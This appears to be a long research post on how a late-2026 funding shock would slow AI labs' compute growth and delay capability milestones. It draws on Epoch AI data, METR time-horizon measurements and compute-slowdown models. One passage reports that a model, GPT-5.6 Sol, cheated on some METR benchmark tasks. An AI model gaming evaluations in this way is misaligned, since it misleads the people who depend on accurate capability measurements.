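In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow because bigger projects take longer to complete. A lab can rent a few hundred chips within days, but if it needs a million, it has to wait for someone to build a data center, and beyond that for power plants and chip factories. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the lead time, which is the time between planning a project and using the result.

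| Investment in compute | What the lab has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

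Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030. Because lead times lengthen, Epoch AI expected it to reach that level around 2035 instead.

Nobody knows how much money a model trained with a thousand times more compute would make, and finding out in one step would cost trillions of dollars. Investors therefore prefer to pay for a smaller increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next one. Investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

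Cautious investors and slow construction together hold back growth in compute more than either would alone. Suppose investors will pay for a tenfold increase in compute at each step, but wait for the results before paying for the next step. If a step takes L years, compute grows by a factor of 10^(1/L) a year. That is tenfold if each step takes one year, about 3.2-fold if it takes two, and about 2.2-fold if it takes three. Longer steps slow growth even if investors remain just as optimistic. If investors also become more cautious, they may pay for smaller steps or insist on seeing finished buildings first, which slows growth further.

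Epoch AI acknowledges several ways to shorten this delay. Investors could use better benchmarks to estimate what a model is worth before anyone sells it. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and large upfront spending can speed up construction. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Epoch AI also says the added delay could be much shorter than its best guess.

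The predicted slowdown has not yet reached the largest labs. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. One reason is that the labs rented from many suppliers at once, so they didn't have to wait for a single enormous project. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic increased their compute faster than the industry did. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is still outside the top labs, so they could continue to gain share for some time even if chip production grew more slowly.

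The evidence for longer building times is stronger at individual sites. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest AI data center doubled every seven months from August 2024. Colossus 2 in Tennessee was due to set a new record in July 2026, with the computing power of 1.1 million H100 chips. The next big increases are not due until October and November 2027, when a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million. That is a doubling about every ten months, whereas the earlier trend would put the record at about 5.6 million by then. Epoch AI had compiled this schedule by June, before credit tightened, so money is unlikely to be the main reason for the slower growth.

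Investors have also behaved much as Epoch AI expected. Lenders are paying for Anthropic's TPUs in stages, and Nvidia has so far guaranteed only part of OpenAI's Ohio campus.

### How labs divide their compute

A lab that gets less compute than it planned has to choose what to cut. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and development and half for serving customers (inference), though another estimate by Epoch AI puts inference at 40%. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training that year and $2.7 billion on inference, so inference was also about 40% of the total.

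The training runs that produce released models take only a small part of research compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on these final runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. Final runs took 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. These are rough estimates of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual calculations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

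If half of a lab's compute goes to research and a tenth of that to final training runs, the final runs use about 5% of the total. The lab could double the compute for final runs by taking about a ninth of the compute it uses for experiments. This is why Epoch AI thought in 2025 that labs could keep increasing the compute in their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total compute grew more slowly. A funding shock could therefore badly damage research before it shrank the largest training run.

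A hypothetical lab has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for customers, 45 for experiments and 5 for final runs. It plans to triple all three within a year, but a funding shock leaves it with 200 units instead of 300. If it still gives customers the planned 150 and final runs the planned 15, only 35 are left for experiments, over a fifth less than at the start, even though its total compute has doubled. If it limits customers to 100 and keeps final runs at 15, it has 85 for experiments, almost twice as many as at the start.

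Moving compute from customers to research has become technically easier in some ways. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has built software that assigns work across four families of chips and several clouds. Newer hardware also handles more customer requests for the same raw computing power. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. A lab whose customers' use grows more slowly than this capacity can serve them with a smaller share of its compute. But OpenAI says that training, high-volume inference and continuously running agents need different chips, networks and power.

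The larger obstacle is lost revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. If half of that spending served customers, each dollar of that half brought in about $3.40. A lab that has just lost access to outside money would find it hard to give up that revenue. Research is more exposed because outside money pays for much of it. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of about $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). The $21 billion shortfall slightly exceeded the $19 billion it spent on research and development.

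### When a shock in late 2026 would reach training

If lenders and shareholders stopped funding all new AI projects in December 2026, the shock would be far more severe than the autumn's tightening. Even so, chips already in data centers would keep running, because their owners would earn more by renting them out cheaply than by switching them off. Projects with committed money would also continue.

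The credit shock could spread fastest through short rental contracts. According to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029, but either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. A lab with a similar contract and no cash could lose a large amount of compute by March 2027, though a competitor could then rent the same chips. Anthropic would probably not have to cancel, because at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due over the following twelve months.

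A drop in chip orders would take longer to affect labs. Epoch AI estimates that large orders take about half a year to arrive, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes several more months between a sale and the day a lab can use the chips. If orders fell in December 2026, labs would therefore begin to run short of chips in about the last third of 2027. A data center already under construction could open on time but partly empty, because the money for a building often doesn't cover the chips.

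Labs would notice the missing buildings even later, because a data center due to start construction in early 2027 would have opened between 2028 and 2030. Labs sign for such capacity far ahead. OpenAI has said that securing compute "requires commitments made years in advance", according to Briefly's *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'*. Anthropic's October prospectus included contracts for $125–150 billion of compute that starts only between 2028 and 2031. These contracts don't guarantee delivery, since the suppliers may still need to raise the money to build.

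A lab also needs time to turn compute into a model. Denain and Wu assume that a developer pays for a model's final training run about a quarter before release, and the experiments that shape the model come earlier. Adding up these delays gives rough dates for when labs would have to cut back. A well-funded lab would first have to cut experiments in late 2027. Its largest training runs would probably not shrink until 2028, and the first affected models would be released that year. A lab with little cash and short contracts could have to cut experiments by spring 2027. Well-funded labs might start saving compute in early 2027 if they saw the shortage coming.

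## How far a cut in investment would delay AI capabilities

If a funding shock left labs short of compute, their models would improve more slowly. In the most direct estimate of this effect, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) conclude that if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast. Two years of half-speed growth would therefore delay every later milestone by one year. Measurements from 2026 suggest the delay could be shorter, because AI has improved faster than the growth of compute alone would explain.

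Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and then has AI agents try the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed four times out of five.

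### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start with an equation that turns compute into capability:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute a lab uses to train the model, and A is the efficiency of its methods. If researchers find a way to get the same result from half the compute, A doubles. Effective compute is A times C, and F is whatever function converts it into a time horizon.

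A second equation, which they take from the economics of innovation, describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast A rises. E is the compute a lab uses for experiments, and λ determines how much faster methods improve when the lab runs more experiments. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E stays the same, this growth slows as A rises, so a lab has to keep increasing its experimental compute to keep its methods improving at a steady percentage rate.

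For A to grow steadily, E^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, which means that

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that A gets close to this path within months, because compute is growing so fast.

The first equation also implies that the time horizon grows at a rate of γ × (growth of C + growth of A), where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. If training and experiments keep their shares of a lab's research compute, C and E both grow as fast as the total. Putting all this together gives the main result:

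growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect of more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same methods makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. λ/β is about 0.95, according to separate work on OpenAI. With both effects, ten times the research compute makes the horizon nearly eight times as long.

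The result is useful for forecasting only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has been constant, because the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 while compute also grew at a steady rate. At OpenAI, the horizon and compute grew almost equally fast. If γ is constant, F is a power law, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

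Two steady trends over the same six years are weak evidence that one caused the other. Labs also hired more researchers and collected more data in that period.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for models that differed in compute but not in methods. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, and each developer trained its sizes in nearly the same way. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

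The researchers estimated most of the horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. This gave them 30 data points. After they allowed for a different starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, one shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The largest models fell slightly below the line. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text relative to their size. Developers probably kept that ratio steadier across the models in METR's trend. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for the difference by using the smallest amount of compute that could have produced an equally good model, which raised the R² to 0.949.

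A curve that flattens as compute rises fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, but a more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one. If the flattening is real, each tenfold increase in compute adds less than the one before.

The straight line holds fairly well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive because it covers only two model families. Both families also date from 2024, before labs began spending heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

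### Forecasts from OpenAI's 2025 plans

Whitfill and colleagues calculated dates from the model using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those plans, compute would grow about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly afterward. OpenAI has since revised its plans, so the dates are more useful as an illustration than as a current forecast.

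On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2029, but with the slowdown it would not do so until 2033. The slowdown would delay 80% reliability on month-long tasks by seven years and 50% reliability on week-long tasks by about two years.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute also diminish, as the flattening curve suggests, the forecast delays are much longer, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two.

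These long delays all come from a slowdown that never ends. A financial shock might last only a few years.

### A rule for temporary shocks

If compute growth falls to a fraction f of its normal rate for T years and then recovers, every later milestone arrives (1 − f) × T years late. During the slowdown, a lab makes only as much progress as it would normally make in f × T years. It then returns to its old speed, so the delay stays the same. For example, compute growth at half the normal rate for two years delays later milestones by (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1 year, as does a complete halt in growth for one year.

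Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale. For a lab whose compute normally quadruples every year, half speed means doubling every year.

Catch-up spending reduces the delay, because f is then greater than one and (1 − f) × T is negative. A year at one and a half times the normal speed recovers half a year. A permanent slowdown keeps adding to the delay. The table shows how much different shocks would delay milestones normally one, three or five years away.

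| Compute growth | Due in 1 year | Due in 3 years | Due in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed for two years, then normal | 1 year late | 1 year late | 1 year late |
| Half speed for two years, 1.5 times normal speed for two years, then normal | 1 year late | 4 months late | on time |
| 20% slower permanently | 3 months late | 9 months late | 15 months late |
| Half speed permanently | 1 year late | 3 years late | 5 years late |

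A full recovery like the one in the second row would be hard to achieve. A lab whose compute normally quadruples every year would have to increase it eightfold in each of the two catch-up years. More money alone wouldn't make that possible if chips or powered sites were scarce, or if developers had stopped building during the shock. A mild but lasting slowdown can also cause a longer delay than a severe but temporary one. For example, growing 20% more slowly for good delays a milestone five years away more than growing at half speed for two years does.

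The rule is more reliable than the forecasts of specific dates because it doesn't depend on F. A temporary shock delays when a lab reaches each level of effective compute, and it delays the capabilities that come with that level by the same amount. Diminishing returns would make a milestone arrive later even without a shock, but they wouldn't change the delay the shock adds.

Labs may face a slowdown even without a financial shock, because their compute can't grow faster than the chip industry forever. If OpenAI's compute growth fell from fourfold a year, its rate in 2025, to the industry's 2.5-fold, f would be about 0.66, and each year at that rate would delay its progress by about four months. A credit shock would add to this delay.

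The delay also depends on how a lab divides its compute, and the same loss of funding can delay one lab almost three times as long as another. In the earlier example, a lab plans to triple its compute in a year but only doubles it. The delay rule puts it a little over four months behind, assuming it cuts every use of compute in proportion. If it protects both its customers and its final training runs, the whole cut falls on experiments. Using 0.95 for λ/β, the lab ends up about seven months behind once the lack of experiments has had its full effect on its methods. If it limits service to customers instead, it falls only about two and a half months behind.

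### Researchers and automated research

The basic model leaves out researchers, but Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on both experiments and staff, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so two years of halved compute growth would cause a delay of about 11 months. If the lab also had to hire more slowly, the delay would be closer to a year.

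A cut in investment may also change what researchers work on. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a bear market would push labs to build products that make money and put less effort into AI that can do AI research. Progress toward the most advanced systems could then slow even if compute kept growing. One commenter pointed out that Google had reached the front of the field while running a profitable business, which suggests that earning money and doing frontier research don't have to conflict.

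A bigger gap is that Whitfill and colleagues rule out a takeoff driven by software alone. They assume that compute limits research, so AI systems that act as researchers can't speed it up much without more chips. METR's recent work at Anthropic casts doubt on this. METR estimates that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, probably mostly because AI now does some of the research, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check the explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

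If AI does more of the research, a cut in compute could matter less or more. It would matter less if AI researchers found improvements that need few experiments. It could matter more because AI researchers, unlike human ones, need chips to run as well as for their experiments. A lab with 20% less compute than planned might have to run fewer AI researchers or fewer experiments.

### The forecasts against 2026 measurements

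The seven-month doubling time already looked slow when Whitfill and colleagues published their forecasts in November 2025. Three months earlier, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) published a revised set of tasks in January, increasing the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The average doubling time since 2019 remained about six and a half months, but recent doublings had been faster than that average.

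In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the old trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted 24 hours for that date and raised her prediction to more than 100 after this result. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

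The measurements soon became even less certain. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

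In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results on a new set of tasks, many of them longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that length had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, it would have reached 40 hours only in early 2028, more than a year later than it did. The actual result fell between Cotra's two predictions.

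Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts therefore started from a trend that was too slow. The result is little evidence of whether slower compute growth would slow AI, because the slowdown in OpenAI's plans was not due until about 2028. But it affects which milestones a slowdown could delay. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI will succeed at month-long tasks half the time by about mid-2027, before a credit shock in late 2026 would have much effect on well-funded labs. The four-year delay in the original forecast would disappear.

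A delay of a given length would also reduce capability more at the 2026 pace of progress than at the old pace. A one-year delay would leave a lab with a time horizon 10% as long as it would otherwise have had, compared with about 30% at the old pace.

Compute growth probably explains part of the acceleration. The horizon now grows about tenfold a year. At OpenAI, it grew in step with compute until 2025. If that relationship still held, a fourfold annual increase in compute would account for about 60% of the horizon's current growth on a logarithmic scale. If the other 40% comes from sources that a shock wouldn't affect, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by only 30%, and two years at that slower rate would delay progress by about seven months. If the other 40% also needs more compute every year, the delay is still a full year. This calculation is rough because it compares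 OpenAI's total compute in 2025 with progress across all labs in 2026.

The post *METR Time Horizons* offers an explanation for the acceleration that doesn't involve automated research. Reinforcement learning used to take up a small part of labs' compute, so labs could increase that part much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a sizable share, it can grow only as fast as the total, and the post predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November measurements don't show this slowdown yet. If it happens, progress will depend more closely on the growth of total compute, and a funding cut will slow progress more than it would have in 2026.

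### Whether time horizons measure the right thing

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% across different ways of analyzing METR's data. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who did the tasks were unusually fast or slow. When the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error that large moves a milestone's date by a little over four months.

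However, multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If models crossed this easy stretch before 2025, the old trend may overstate how much capability each increase in compute will bring. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, which is closer to what Whitfill and colleagues assume.

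METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can usually check. Faisal reports that no model met the standard on tasks that depend on judgment. Using data from inside two labs, Naam (2026) found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

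Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence are badly wrong. By his figures, many useful abilities are probably further away than METR's chart suggests. More of them would then arrive after compute growth had slowed, so a credit shock could delay them even if it came too late to delay success on month-long benchmark tasks.

### Models that include the return on investment

Whitfill and colleagues choose a path for compute and calculate its effect on capability, but they don't model how capability affects investment. A delay in capability could reduce labs' revenue, which would leave them with less to spend on compute and cause a further delay.

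Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a feedback loop between AI investment and the output of the whole economy. In the model, investment in chips, data centers and research increases effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. This automation raises output, and part of the additional output goes back into AI. Rapid expansion carries extra costs, which limit how fast compute can grow.

In *GATE*, an imaginary planner who can see the future chooses the level of investment that maximizes people's total consumption over time. After a temporary cut, the planner would normally try to catch up, because AI would still be as valuable as before. How much of the delay it could recover would depend on the extra cost of building quickly. *GATE* is therefore a reasonable guide to a shock in which investors still believe in AI but briefly can't get money, though it leaves out labs going bankrupt and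 lenders refusing to lend.

An optional part of *GATE* comes closer to modelling a loss of confidence. In it, investors are uncertain how much compute AI will need to automate work, and they update their beliefs as they see results. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. If a shock delayed a model that would have convinced investors, they could stay cautious for longer, which would make the total delay longer than (1 − f) × T.

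In theory, a cut in funding could even prevent some progress permanently. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, describe an AI developer's capital K with this equation:

dK/dt = r × K^ζ − δ × K − χ

The first term is the money the developer reinvests, the second is depreciation, and χ is the cost of running its AI. Money can drive runaway growth only if ζ is greater than one, so that doubling the capital more than doubles reinvestment. Even then, the capital has to be above a critical level, and a shock that pushed it below that level could stop the process altogether. These conditions come from the equation, and nobody has shown that ζ is greater than one for real AI companies. Those companies can also raise money from outside, as Anthropic has done, instead of relying only on reinvested earnings.

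The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on a different feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Its model estimates when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become much better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in large part because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point (AI Futures, 2025).

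That revision is several times the one-year delay from two years of half-speed compute growth, so forecasters' disagreement about automated research matters more for the date of advanced AI than a temporary credit shock of this size does. The effect of a shock also depends on when automated research arrives. Losing compute just before AI takes over much of a lab's research would delay the resulting acceleration as well as the next model. If that point is still many years away, the lab has more time to make up the lost growth.

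## Getting more capability from less computing power

A lab that can't afford the compute it planned to buy can try to get more out of the compute it has. This kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress, though it comes from better data as well as better methods. If efficiency triples in a year, a lab can match last year's model with a third of the training compute.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about threefold a year. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is sixfold, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of the published estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between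 twofold and 50-fold.

The range is so wide because labs rarely publish how much compute they used, leaving researchers few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year.

Training compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, they account for almost 60% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Their share would be about 30% if they improved twofold a year and about 70% if they improved fiftyfold. So if methods kept improving tenfold a year without additional compute, a lab whose compute stopped growing could still advance at more than half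 its normal speed.

### Methods that need scale

Researchers need compute to test new methods, as the slowdown model in the previous section assumes. A method that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

The benefit of a good method may depend on how much compute a lab has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, removed modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed to perform equally well. Most components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

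Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers, the design behind most current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that transformers began to replace in 2017. Transformers needed about an eighth of the compute that LSTMs did to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute of notable models in 2023, they estimate that methods had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. At the small scale of their experiments, the gain was less than 100-fold.

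The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of the 3,360-fold efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both save more compute at larger scale. A lab that already uses transformers gains more from the switch only if it keeps adding compute. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same period and judged this kind of scale dependence negligible.

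The 3,360-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, and the 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since 2023.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple formula for an extreme case of scale dependence:

capability = min(A, T) × T

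A is the quality of a lab's methods and T is its training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. If researchers double A but not T, capability stays at 100. If T then doubles too, capability rises to 400. The paper also suggests that labs may have developed methods that suit large budgets because their budgets were growing. If so, labs that ran short of compute might start finding methods that suit small budgets.

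Better data may depend less on scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public model designs and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and the newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. A lab could keep improving its data without paying for a larger training run. But Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. A lab can also gain only so much from filtering the same internet text.

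They also think the main achievement of model research was to make larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. A lab that can't afford larger runs gets little from this achievement.

### Replacing compute with researchers

A lab with too little compute could hire more researchers, who might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Whether this works depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard production function:

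R = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

R is the lab's total research effort, K its research compute, L its research labor, and γ the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so the scarcer one limits what the lab can do.

The table shows research effort after a lab loses half its research compute, as a percentage of the level before the cut. It gives compute and labor equal weight.

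| Labor after the cut | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73% | 67% |
| Doubled | 113% | 80% |
| Ten times as much | 374% | 95% |
| Unlimited | no limit | just under 100% |

The immediate loss is similar in both cases. But when σ is 2, the lab can make up for it with 67% more labor, and when σ is 0.5, no amount of labor is enough.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Pay rose relative to the price of compute, and the labs used more compute per employee. The size of that shift implies a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes. However, experiments require more compute as frontier models grow. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many near-frontier experiments a lab could run with its compute, their estimate of σ fell to about zero, which would mean that additional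 researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

The data are too poor to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each lab used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the lab used for training. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate of 2.58 dropped to 0.89, which would make compute and labor complements.

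If near-frontier experiments are what matters, the damage from a funding shock depends on what a lab cuts. A lab that halves both its research compute and the size of its largest training run can do as many near-frontier experiments as before, but only half as many if it protects the training run and halves just its research compute.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese lab DeepSeek is the standard example of progress with limited computing power. US export controls kept it from buying Nvidia's best chips, so it used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. In December 2024 it released V3, which performed about as well as the best downloadable American models. A month later it released R1, which reasons through problems step by step and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, released only a few months earlier.

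DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many readers took this to be the cost of building a frontier model, but it leaves out earlier research and test runs, as the report acknowledged, and also salaries, data and the cost of buying a cluster. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which excludes the cost of V3.

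If the final training run took the same share of research compute spending at DeepSeek as at Z.ai and MiniMax (12–23%), DeepSeek spent roughly $25–45 million on research compute to produce V3. That is several times the widely quoted cost of that run, but less than 1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

DeepSeek trained V3 with about one-eleventh of the roughly 31 million chip-hours that Meta had used for its largest Llama 3.1 model five months earlier. Epoch AI argues that it is not so mysterious that DeepSeek caught up with less compute if training methods become several times more efficient each year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model from another developer, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and needed 3% of its training compute.

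Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it helps a lab catch up but doesn't help the leader move ahead. The 60-fold estimate has the same limitation, because it measures how quickly the cost of reaching an existing level of capability falls. If a credit shock slowed the leading labs, their followers would have fewer new models to learn from. Leaders can also keep their methods secret, which *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says could substantially slow smaller developers' progress.

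DeepSeek and many of its Chinese competitors let anyone download their models. In late 2026, the best of these models are some months behind the strongest American ones. If the gap is six months, and the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the Chinese models can handle tasks about a third as long as the American models can. Labs with less compute have stayed close to the frontier, but none of them has taken the lead.

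### Spending more compute on each answer

Labs can also improve a model's answers by using more compute each time it responds, which is called inference scaling. A reasoning model such as o1 or R1 writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. But a reasoning model's answers cost considerably more to produce.

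OpenAI made large gains without a new base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, and that 18 months of improvement came from later stages of training, mainly reinforcement learning. This still took a lot of compute, because OpenAI was scaling up reinforcement learning.

Inference scaling, which improves answers by using more compute on each one, turns an up-front investment into a running cost. Suppose a lab could get the same improvement from $1 billion of additional training or from five cents of additional compute per answer. The additional compute is cheaper until the model has given 20 billion answers. It also has a large advantage when investors are nervous, because customers can pay the five cents as they go and the lab doesn't have to raise $1 billion before it knows whether anyone wants the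 better product.

However, the additional compute comes from the same kinds of chips, which somebody has to buy in advance. If each answer takes ten times as much compute, a lab can produce only a tenth as many answers unless it takes chips away from research. Newer hardware has eased this problem by running agents more efficiently, but a shock that cut chip orders would also delay the arrival of newer hardware. In a shortage, labs would probably reserve the longest reasoning for tasks that customers pay a lot for, such as finding a serious bug.

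### AI that does AI research

AI agents now do some of the research that makes models more efficient. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the newest detailed figures. In October, the company's agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On four- to eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers delegating more suitable tasks.

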